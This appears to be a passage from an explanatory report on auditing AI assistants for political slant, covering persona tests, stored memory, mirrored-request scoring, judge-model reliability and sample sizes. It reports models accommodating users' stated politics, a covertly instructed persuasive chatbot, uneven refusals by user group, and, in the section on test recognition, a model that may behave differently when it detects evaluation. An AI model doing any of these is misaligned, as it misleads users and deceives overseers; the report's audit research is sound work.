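When the prompt gave no information about the asker, the models were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the researchers added "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," the share fell by 28 to 62 points depending on the model, to between 14% and 43%. The same sentence with "progressive Democrat" raised the share by only 10 to 17 points, to between 85% and 93%.

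A model might read that sentence as an instruction to answer the way a conservative would. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift. But answers also moved right, though less, when the asker claimed to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and that claim is harder to mistake for an instruction.

By Wasserstein distance, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left. Much of this difference is a ceiling effect, since a model that already sides with Democrats on 74% of questions can rise by at most 26 points but fall by 74. The progressive sentence produced roughly half of the largest possible shift, and the conservative one produced between two-fifths and four-fifths. The distance measure is also limited because each model gave a single answer to each question while real Democrats were divided, so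 even the most typical Democratic answer would be some distance from theirs. The eightfold ratio is unstable too, because its denominator is close to zero. When the researchers averaged four runs, the models moved no closer to Democrats after the progressive sentence.

### Were the models accommodating the auditor?

Törnberg and Schimmel draw a bolder conclusion from their results. They argue that models infer that an academic is running a standard audit, predict that academics prefer left-leaning answers, and give those answers. If so, audits that find a left-wing bias are partly measuring how models adapt their answers to the auditor.

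The models usually took the default asker for a researcher. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked them to describe the person asking, 94% of the 353 usable descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. They also asked the models to guess which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the models had no information about the asker, 75% of their guesses matched the answer Democrats prefer. That share rose to 87% for a progressive asker and fell to 19% for a conservative one.

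This is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that favors the Democratic answer may just predict that the asker wants it too. The models also rated the default asker's politics 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the midpoint.

The researchers also point out that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right for a conservative asker (r = 0.80). They argue that a model with fixed left-wing views should have resisted. But with only six models, the 95% interval for this correlation runs from about zero to 0.98. A model that starts further left also has further to move to reach the same conservative answer, whatever the reason for its starting position.

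A better test is to replace the researcher with somebody else. Törnberg and Schimmel tried this on the 30 most partisan questions:

| Who the asker claimed to be | Change in distance from Democrats' answers |
|---|---|
| A progressive Democrat | −0.07 |
| A student doing civics homework | −0.01 |
| A retiree filling in a survey | +0.03 |
| An ordinary American answering a survey | +0.04 |
| A conservative Republican | +0.47 |

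The models' answers barely moved when the user was presented as a retiree. If the models leaned left mainly to please a researcher, their answers should have moved well to the right. The test isn't conclusive, because the retiree and the ordinary American both mentioned a survey, which could have signaled that a researcher was involved. Telling the models outright that a university researcher was auditing them changed the share of Democratic-leaning answers by no more than five points. That could happen whether or not the models lean left to please researchers, because they may already have been responding as if a researcher were asking.

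The experiment clearly shows that models accommodate people who announce their politics, but it gives little reason to think the usual left lean is mostly a response to auditors. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown the lean would disappear with a neutral prompt. Even so, an audit that uses a single prompt does not show what the same model tells a conservative.

### Refusing some users and answering others

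Those models had to pick an answer, but an assistant in ordinary use can decline to take a side. In the September 2026 audit, where scripted users revealed their views over seven messages, Timoneda recorded declining as a separate result. An answer counted as declining if it set out both sides without endorsing either. For abortion, Timoneda scored the other answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The five personas ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and the last column of the table shows how far the scores moved toward the user's side with each step between personas.

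| Model | Declined to take a position | Answered more often | Shift toward the user per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | Liberals | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | Liberals | 1.53 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | Liberals | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | No clear difference | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Conservatives | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | Nobody | – |

GPT-5.5 answered almost everyone. Its average score ranged from 8.4 for liberal users to 4.8 for strongly conservative ones, so the latter group got a compromise rather than agreement. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. Those positions were moderate on average, so an auditor who looked only at their content would miss the main difference, which was how often Claude took a position with each group.

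Scoring each refusal as a neutral 5 would place several of these models close to the center. It would also hide the difference between Gemma, which refused everybody, and DeepSeek, which gave strongly conservative users an average score of 0.1 when it took a position and gave other users liberal answers.

The shifts in the table are less certain for models that rarely answered. DeepSeek's figure rests on 178 answers, and the cases where it took a side may differ between personas in ways that distort the comparison. Timoneda checked this by scoring every refusal at whichever end of the scale would most weaken the result. On abortion, only GPT's accommodation survived, though few real patterns would survive such a harsh test when most answers are missing.

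Declining the direct question also didn't keep a model neutral. DeepSeek's last replies to users' own statements before they asked whether abortion should be legal averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals. Mistral's averaged 3.7 and 8.3.

All six models accommodated users on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, the harmless topic that Timoneda included as a control. The models could therefore adapt to users, but they held back on abortion. Timoneda calls this restraint a policy, which reasonably describes the behavior, but outsiders can't tell whether a company chose it or it emerged from training.

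Four of the models answered climate skeptics nearly the same way they answered people who accepted the science. Gemma declined to take a position in almost half of its answers to skeptics, but endorsed the scientific consensus when it did take one. Grok scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the consensus when the user had revealed nothing. It scored 6.8 with strong skeptics, and 8.4 even with users who strongly accepted the science. It took the skeptics' side outright in a fifth to a third of its answers to them. Every model condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathized with it.

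Grok was also the only model that accommodated users on a subject they had not mentioned. After the abortion questions, the script asked about access to guns, and Grok's answers followed the user's views on abortion.

Timoneda also ran the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. With refusals scored as 5, the two versions averaged 5.10 and 4.72, a small difference that barely reflects a large drop in the scores for liberal users. When Grok 3 took a position, it accommodated both sides, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives, but its average scores for liberals were between 3.9 and 4.7. Grok 3's averages of 9.2 and 1.9 come from few answers, because it usually declined until the user had pressed it twice, and the comparison between versions was not part of the registered plan.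 Even so, a drop of about five points for liberal users is hard to attribute to chance.

### One sentence of memory

Most people never announce their politics the way a scripted test user does, but an assistant with memory may have picked them up over months of conversations. In April 2026, the Columbia Journalism Review noted that no study had directly tested how personalization affects the news and sources that chatbots present. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested this in October with TRACE, an open system for testing AI agents. TRACE lets researchers control the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory, so they can change one stored memory and keep everything else the same.

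Hagar gave six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the midterms. For each question, every search returned the same ten articles: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one that advanced a false claim or conspiracy theory. This kept the articles the same for all users, which live search might not have done. Each trial had either no memory or a single sentence about the user, in a hidden message just before the question. With ten versions of the memory and ten repetitions, there were 3,000 trials.

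A memory that the user liked a particular publisher had the largest effect. It made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. With GPT-6 Luna, the chance rose from 8% to 58% for a right-leaning publisher. A memory that the user kept a houseplant on their desk had no detectable effect, so the models were responding to the memory's content and not just its presence.

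Party had a smaller effect. The memory "The user identifies as a Republican" shifted the first three citations to the right by 0.125 on a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. The Democratic version shifted them left by only 0.035, and the interval included zero. Hagar suggests that the citations already leaned left and had less room to move. That can explain only part of the difference, because the models started between −0.10 and −0.36, far from −1. Memories that the user was a college professor or a real estate broker, jobs that lean heavily toward one party, had no clear effect.

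Another memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the integrity of the election. This memory shifted citations to the right about as much as the Republican memory did. It also made Claude Opus 5.5 cite the article with the false claim in 54% of answers, up from 24%. The three OpenAI models never cited those articles. A model can cite an article without endorsing it. Because the memory combined distrust of the media with a theory about the election, it is unclear which caused these changes.

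Hagar warns that commercial assistants may behave differently. Their memories build up over many conversations, so a fact about someone's political party may sit among hundreds of others about their job, diet and children, where it is much easier to overlook than a lone sentence just before the question.

### Real accounts in the last days before the midterms

For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton University tested ChatGPT with memories it had built up through people's ordinary use. Between October 31 and November 3, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Participants described their politics in a survey that the researchers did not share with ChatGPT, then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts. The questions covered the candidates' positions,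 the Trump administration, local election news and how to vote. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

Repeating the questions separates the effect of memory from chance. Like twin accounts, the two answers without memory show how much answers differ by chance alone:

effect of memory = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between two answers without memory

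For example, if two answers without memory differed by 0.5 points on average, and answers with and without memory differed by 0.6, the extra 0.1 would be due to memory. The actual extra gap was about 0.1 points, or 0.12 SD, on a scale from −3 (favors Democrats) to 3 (favors Republicans).

This gap has no direction, so it would also grow if memory only made the answers more erratic. The researchers therefore checked which way the answers moved and found that, with memory on, they shifted 0.10 SD toward the participant's own party (p < 0.05). That is about 0.08 points, as if one answer in twelve had moved by a full point. The SD here is the spread of the answers, not of people's opinions, so this figure can't be compared with the 0.034 SD by which eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views on UBI.

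ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Memory was on both times, but with so few cases that could easily be chance. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasized. In one published example, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer that favored the Democrat by 1.5 points with memory off and a neutral one with memory on. A shift toward the user's party can therefore make an answer more balanced.

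The Algorithms+Elections Project found no substantial differences in the sources ChatGPT used with or without memory, although answers with memory cited government websites slightly less often and were 3% shorter (quoted in Tameez 2026, Nieman Lab). Hagar, by contrast, found large changes in citations. The most likely reason for the difference is that few real users have a favorite newspaper recorded in a sentence right before their question.

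These results are preliminary. The researchers published them within a week of the election and warned that the numbers might change as they refined the method. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2026) reposted the results unchanged on November 18, with the same warning. The participants may not be typical users, since they had agreed to install an extension that ran questions through their accounts. Even with memory off, ChatGPT often has access to a user's name, approximate location and usage data, so the comparison does not measure any accommodation based on those.

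Still, this is the best evidence so far about accommodation in ordinary use, because each person served as their own comparison and the histories were real. It suggests that audits in which users announce their party exaggerate how much accommodation most people experience. Those audits also used different models and questions, so the size of the exaggeration is unknown.

### Models that recognize a test

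An assistant could also treat auditors differently from everyone else, whatever politics the auditors claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when OpenAI was evaluating it. The finding comes from safety evaluations and doesn't show that the model changes its political answers when it detects an audit. But if it did, auditors might get careful, balanced answers while ordinary users got slanted ones. Adding more personas would not help if the model recognized all of them as tests.

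Multiple-choice questions are easy to recognize, since the models describe the person asking them as a pollster or researcher. Auditors can make their questions less conspicuous by borrowing real users' wording, including typos and irrelevant details, and by placing the political question in a conversation about something else. They can also ask the same question from sock-puppet accounts and from the accounts of real volunteers with similar politics. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the assistant may have recognized the puppets, or the puppets' histories may be too thin. Either way, the auditors would know not to rely on the puppets alone. Volunteers' accounts are an imperfect check, because a batch of identical questions written by political scientists may look like a test even when it comes from a three-year-old account.

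### Telling a push from agreement

To find out whether an assistant is pushing opinion in one direction, auditors need to know both its average answer and how the answer varies with the user's views. Suppose half of an assistant's users support a cap on rent increases and half oppose it, and researchers again score answers from 0 (against) to 10 (for), with 5 as balanced. Four invented assistants might answer like this:

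| What the assistant does | Score with supporters | Score with opponents | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors the cap with everyone | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Agrees with everyone | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Agrees with supporters and stays neutral with opponents | 9 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Argues against each user's view | 3 | 7 | 5 | −4 |

An assistant that agrees with everyone would look perfectly balanced if an audit reported only averages. It does not push the public either way, but it may leave people surer of what they already thought. An assistant that agrees with only one side pushes the public toward that side and may also make people on that side surer of their views. Grok 4.3 was close to this on abortion, since it accommodated conservatives but not liberals. The chatbot in the eight-week experiment argued against each user's view of UBI, so its gap would have been negative. An audit that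 used only undecided personas could have missed this completely, because the chatbot took a random side with undecided users.

The average also depends on who the users are. If 70% of them supported the cap, the assistant that agrees with everyone would average 5.8 and appear to favor the cap, although its behavior would be the same. Auditors should report the score for each group before combining them.

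To combine results across groups, auditors need to weight each group by its share of the people who ask the assistant about the subject. Those people may differ from both the general public and the assistant's other users. The combined figure also depends on how many askers reveal their politics. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, the models were closer to Democrats on roughly 74% of questions with no information about the asker, 89% with a progressive asker and 29% with a conservative one. If a tenth of askers announced each of those identities and the rest revealed nothing, the weighted figure would be about 71%, almost the same as in a standard audit. If a third announced each identity and the remaining third revealed nothing, it would be 64%.

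Researchers can base realistic personas on a sample of real users, including the many who have told the assistant nothing about politics. Each persona would reveal as much as the real user did, and in the same way. Most would then have long histories about work and family with an occasional political remark. Strong partisans who state their views just before asking would appear only as often as they do among real users. Testing them separately is still useful because it shows how far the assistant will adapt its answers, and because a group too small to change the average could be getting answers that nobody else sees.

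## Scoring answers and counting the conversations needed

After collecting an assistant's answers, auditors judge how one-sided each one is. The simplest method is to check whether it includes arguments from both sides. By this standard, an answer about a rent cap is balanced if it mentions both the tenants who could afford to stay in their homes and the apartments that developers might not build. The method is easy to understand, but the results depend heavily on which questions auditors ask and how they word them.

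### The Washington Post's test

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) used this method in June to test six models for the Washington Post. The 30 questions came from political scientists at Dartmouth and Stanford and covered subjects such as the death penalty and campaign spending. Schaul sent them through APIs, told the models to answer in 30 words or fewer, and marked by hand whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini gave both sides in the other 93%.

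Thirty questions is a small sample. If they were drawn at random from the political questions people might ask, the 95% interval would be about 63% to 90% for GPT-5.5 and 27% to 61% for Claude. The test shows a clear difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini but cannot rank Claude and Grok.

Google told the Post that it could not reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings about its model. These statements are hard to assess without knowing the companies' prompts and settings. Even with identical settings, an answer that a model gives one time in ten has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten tries. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room for context.

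Anthropic's objection turned out to be a good one. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reports a replication with two of the models that removed the restrictions step by step:

| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| Without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
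| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

A question counted as fringe unless at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. This rule removed, for example, a question about whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources. Claude gave no one-sided answers, but its 95 answers covered only 19 questions, so the result is not conclusive. A model that was one-sided on 15% of such questions would have about a 5% chance of giving no one-sided answers to a random set of 19.

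Two newer models then rescored the 95 answers more strictly. Although 81% of GPT-5.5's answers included both sides, 73% showed at least some preference for the left, and 21% contained no substantive consideration of right-leaning arguments. Of Claude's answers, 29% showed a preference for the left, and all contained serious consideration of right-leaning arguments. The Post's instructions had led to an overcount of one-sided answers, but checking only whether both sides appear misses answers that include both and still favor one.

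### Comparing answers to mirrored requests

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic tests its models with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair mirror each other, such as one favoring Democrats' healthcare policies and one favoring Republicans'. A judge model (a language model that scores another model's answers) checks whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The judge also records whether each reply acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refused.

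In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two months later, the Post found that 43% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.8 contained only left-leaning arguments. The difference in versions is probably not the main reason for the contrast, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 describes the model's even-handedness as comparable to Opus 4.7's.

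A more important reason is that Anthropic compares two replies, while the Post judged each answer on its own. A model that wrote an equally strong essay for whichever party the user named could score 100% on even-handedness, even though neither essay gave both sides. In Anthropic's 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% on even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its replies. The mirrored requests also name a position to defend, examine or joke about, so they reveal little about which side a model favors when the user doesn't name one.

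The instructions differed too. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with its public system prompt, which tells Claude to be even-handed, whereas the Post used its own 30-word prompt. However, Claude models can score well on the mirrored test without the public prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% and its predecessor scored 94.9%.

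A high average can hide a slant on one issue. The 1,350 pairs include nine per topic, so if a company slanted only its model's answers about rent control and the model failed all nine pairs, the model's overall score would fall by less than 0.7 percentage points. The score also doesn't show which side the failures favored. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested 11 models and had the judge record whether each pair of replies gave more help to the side in favor, the side against, or neither. Reporting such results for each topic would be much more useful for finding covert persuasion than reporting a single percentage.

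### Omission and false balance

An assistant could give three arguments for a rent cap and three against it, in paragraphs of equal length, and always leave out the opponents' best evidence. A grader who doesn't know that evidence won't notice the omission. To catch this, auditors can ask informed people on each side to list the essential arguments before anyone sees the answers, then count how many appear. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, discuss a similar measure, the OvertonScore, the share of all mainstream perspectives on an issue that an answer includes. They point out that adding a perspective always raises this score, even when it makes the answer too long to read comfortably.

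Equal coverage is the wrong standard where the facts are settled. *Stochastic lies* reports an October 2023 test in which three chatbots were asked about claims Russia was spreading about its war in Ukraine. Depending on the chatbot, between 7% and 40% of the answers that mentioned the Kremlin's view failed to debunk the accompanying false claims. An auditor who checked only whether both perspectives appeared would have counted those answers as balanced.

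*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) avoids this by setting separate rules for factual questions, requests to argue a position, questions with false premises and questions about what someone should do. The researchers based these rules on interviews with senior experts. An answer fails if it presents a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equals. Auditors still have to decide which facts are settled, and many political questions combine facts with values. A question about rent caps, for example, can involve both the factual issue of whether they reduce construction and the value judgment of whether protecting current tenants would justify that reduction. The fairest approach is probably to score the factual claims for accuracy and look for balance only in the rest.

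A rough scale can miss false balance or other changes in how a model handles evidence. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), a judge model scored false balance from 0 to 3, and the scores showed almost no change when users expressed skepticism about science. A finer measure, based on the wording of the answers, showed that a Llama model used about three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus when the user was a skeptic.

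### Slant as readers see it

Auditors can ask ordinary people whether an answer seems slanted instead of applying a rule. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, whose questions the Post later used. More than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, so Republican suspicion of technology companies cannot fully explain the result. People perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and better. Hall warned, though, that people may see a wrong answer as neutral or a correct one as biased.

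Stray and colleagues divided people by their position on each issue instead of by party. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on four of 20 issues, without telling them which model wrote each answer. They define the neutral answer as the one that both sides approve of equally, at the highest level possible, so that no other answer could please one side more without pleasing the other less. Answers with one short paragraph for each side came closest to this most often. Approval of these answers differed by less than 5% between the two sides on average, and was less than 10% below approval of answers that took the reader's side.

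Without special instructions, GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama gave answers that the liberal side liked more, while Grok did not. The Gemini result does not necessarily contradict the Post's, because Stray and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on questions adapted from Reddit, while the Post tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own questions. An answer can also include both sides and still appeal more to one of them.

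Stray and colleagues criticize AI companies' own neutrality tests as proprietary and opaque. This is unfair to Anthropic, which has published its prompts and grading instructions. But they are right that researchers should check neutrality scores against the judgments of people who disagree with each other. Readers' approval is less useful for detecting covert persuasion, because people rarely notice that an argument has been left out if they have never heard it.

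### Sources and checklists of tactics

If an assistant searches the web, auditors can also classify the political leaning of the publishers it cites, as Hagar did in the experiment with stored memories. This could reveal a company that favors landlords' websites, but it doesn't show what the assistant took from each source. *Stochastic lies* found that less than 1% of the sources cited by the chatbot Perplexity were affiliated with the Kremlin, yet only 64% of the chatbot's answers fully agreed with the experts' account. Perplexity may have picked up false claims from articles that quoted them to debunk them.

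OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which a judge model checks responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it with charged language, stating political opinions as the assistant's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing to answer without a good reason. The test excludes web search. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias.

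The 0.01% figure may understate how often political responses were biased, because most of the responses counted had nothing to do with politics. If 1% of them were political, up to 1% of the political ones could have been biased. Even at a rate of 0.01%, an assistant that gave a billion responses a day would produce 100,000 biased ones daily.

A checklist can also cover manipulative tactics such as flattery, guilt and false urgency. Kirgis and colleagues used a checklist of eight kinds of behavior for their long conversations with ChatGPT. Scoring each reply separately showed when a behavior occurred as well as how often. In the app, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help at similar rates overall, but ChatGPT-4o did so most often around the fourth reply.

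Checklists miss persuasion that uses none of the listed tactics, such as politely presenting selected true facts. They can also flag tactics that don't work, as experiments by Akbulut and colleagues on manipulative cues suggest.

### How far to trust the graders

Two graders can agree often because they give most answers the same grade. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgments, while human graders agreed on 85% in a similar comparison. But if two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Researchers often correct for this with kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the graders achieve. With that pass rate, kappa would be (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.56, for the two models and 0.17 for the human graders.

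Agreement also depends on how difficult the judgment is. Schaul used a small OpenAI model to classify repeated answers, and it agreed with a reporter in 98% of cases, but it only had to recognize which side's arguments were present. Placing an answer on a political scale is harder. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the average scores of three judge models with those of three people on 100 answers, chosen from the condition in which the judges disagreed most. The correlation was 0.626, so the judges' scores accounted for about 39% of the variation in the human ratings. Human graders also disagree with each other. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the two human graders' scores had a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviors, and each grader agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other.

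Random grading errors mean auditors must collect more answers, but errors that favor one side can produce a false result however many answers they collect. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they recognized 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A judge model with these tendencies might report a left-wing slant that isn't there. A judge trained on much the same text as the assistant may instead share its slant and grade slanted answers as neutral.

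Judges can also respond to features unrelated to politics. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judge models strongly preferred answers with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Two human readers chose the formatted answers only 57% of the time, though they compared only 30 pairs. Different judges can also apply the same instructions differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply only said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude failed such pairs, which seems right, because a mirrored test should catch an empty reply to one side.

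Auditors can check for these problems by changing the judge. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, used Claude as the judge but did not test any Claude models. The study then rescored every pair with a model from another company, hid the countries' names to see whether the scores changed, and had two people rate 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. Its main conclusions held after these checks.

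Bias in the judge matters less when auditors compare two versions of an assistant, because an error that shifts both scores equally cancels out. But if the judge gives higher scores to answers with bullet points and the new version uses more of them, the bias distorts the comparison.

### How many conversations an audit needs

If an assistant does something in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In the eight-week experiment, UBI came up in 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. An auditor who held 87 similar conversations would have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

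One mention would prove little, because an ordinary assistant sometimes brings up UBI too. Suppose it does so in 1% of conversations. To distinguish that from 3.4%, auditors need to compare conversations with the suspect assistant against conversations with one that has no such instruction, perhaps an earlier version. For the usual 80% power and 5% significance threshold, the number needed in each group is:

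*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.034 and *p*₂ = 0.01, this gives about 583 conversations per group.

Choosing the conversations well can reduce this number. The covert assistant brought up UBI 11% of the time when a participant wrote something that gave it an opening. If auditors held only conversations with such openings, and an ordinary assistant mentioned UBI in 3% of them, the auditors would need 156 conversations per group. But to create those openings, they would first have to suspect that UBI was the subject.

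Grading errors increase the number of conversations needed. Suppose a judge misses a tenth of the real mentions and wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations. Distinguishing a mention rate of 3.4% from one of 1% would then take about 1,330 conversations per group instead of 583. Having a person check the flagged conversations would remove most of the false alarms, and that person would have to read only about one conversation in 20.

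### New questions are worth more than repeats

These calculations assume that each conversation provides independent evidence. Repeating a question provides less, because an assistant tends to answer it in a similar way each time. If auditors ask *k* questions *m* times each, and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same question, the answers are worth:

effective number of answers = *km* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

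With a correlation of 0.5, 100 questions asked ten times each count as 1,000 ÷ 5.5, or about 182 independent answers. More repeats would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would count as no more than 200. Asking 1,000 different questions once each would take the same number of queries and count as 1,000. With the same correlation, the five repeats of the Post's 30 questions would count as 50 independent answers instead of 150.

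This discount applies when auditors want to draw conclusions about questions they did not ask. Repeats are more valuable for checking whether an update changed the answers to a fixed set of questions. Auditors then compare each question's answers before and after the update, so differences between questions cancel out, and repeats reduce the random variation that remains. But if the update slanted only the answers about rent control, auditors would miss it however many repeats they ran, unless the set included a question on that topic.

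### Why detecting a slant does not measure its effect

Under these assumptions, an audit would need about 583 conversations per group to detect the hidden UBI instruction. Detecting the instruction's average effect on opinion would take about 13,600 people per group by the simple formula. The audit needs a smaller sample because the instruction changes the answers directly, while people's opinions also depend on many other things.

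But a subtle omission could persuade many people and still be much harder to detect than a slant that persuades hardly anyone. In the pilot by Velez and colleagues, the assistant that praised social media moved opinion about five times as far as the one with the UBI instruction. An audit could have caught either, but auditors could not have inferred that difference from the size of the slant or the certainty of the finding. Another 10,000 conversations would only have made their estimate of the slant more precise.

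## Who can run these tests, and on what terms

Anyone with a few accounts and some patience can run an answer audit, which takes several hundred conversations. A belief experiment may need tens of thousands of people, and only the company that runs the assistant already has that many users.

### Four routes to the evidence

| Who runs the test | What they can see | What they can assign at random | Realistic scale |
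|---|---|---|---|
| The company, on its own users | Every version and its answers, plus beliefs if it surveys users | Anything, including weights and hidden instructions | Millions of people |
| Researchers, on a platform they build | Every conversation there, plus beliefs | Anything on their platform, but nothing inside ChatGPT or Claude | Thousands of people |
| Researchers, through volunteers' own accounts | The real product's answers, plus beliefs | Settings that users control, or which product people use | Hundreds or thousands of people |
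| Researchers, through accounts they create | The real product's answers | The persona | Hundreds of accounts |

Researchers who build a platform control nearly everything except who takes part. In the three states where Velez and colleagues recruited, 39% of registered voters were Democrats and 31% were Republicans. Velez and colleagues report that 52% of the people they assigned to groups were Democrats and 16% were Republicans. These people were also more likely to have voted in 2022 (61%, compared with 48% of registered voters in those states).

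The Princeton researchers used volunteers' accounts to test ChatGPT's memory because those accounts have real histories. Morosini and colleagues note that recruiting volunteers is expensive, that researchers can't study kinds of users who don't volunteer, and that nobody has recorded what volunteers were exposed to before the study. Researchers could also run a belief experiment without the company's help by paying volunteers to use a randomly assigned assistant for two months and then surveying them, much as Gauthier and colleagues assigned feeds on X. This would compare whole products, so it could not isolate the effect of a hidden instruction.

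Sock-puppet accounts raise the fewest ethical problems because they deceive a company rather than a person. Morosini and colleagues did not let their accounts post on X, where other people might have seen the activity.

Recruitment is a bigger obstacle than money for outsiders trying to match a company's samples. Velez and colleagues paid each person up to $56 for the eight weeks and the final survey. At that rate, the 37,000 participants needed to detect a one-point shift would have cost about $2 million, which a large foundation could afford, but recruiting them would have taken tens of millions of emails. A company can skip recruitment by assigning a random 1% of its users to a holdout group, as Twitter did, and those users already use the product for their own reasons.

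A company testing its own assistant would be looking for evidence against itself. It could choose issues on which it expected no effect, publish the reassuring results and withhold the rest. A test that found a shift in votes would invite lawsuits and new laws, so a company may prefer not to know. A company that wanted to sway an election could also use an experiment on millions of users to find out which slant worked best.

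Outsiders can reduce the conflict of interest if they choose the questions, register the analysis in advance and have the right to publish whatever they find. They would also need a way to check that the company ran the versions it said it ran.

### Anthropic's 2026 pilot

In the spring of 2026, three outside groups designed their own studies of how people use Claude. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each analyzed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied the general chatbot, and METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

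The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a person was asking for, and Claude answered them for every conversation in the sample. Anthropic's software then grouped similar answers and dropped any group with too few users or conversations. The researchers received only descriptions of the remaining groups and their sizes, and did not read any conversations. Using this method, Stanford researchers found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo.

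The method depends heavily on how researchers word their questions, and the outside groups had little chance to correct mistakes. Anthropic's own staff revise their questions over several weeks. Letting the outside groups do the same would have required a privacy review each time, so they practiced on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on the real data. Anthropic removed all results from one Oxford question because it strongly suspected the wording had caused misleading descriptions.

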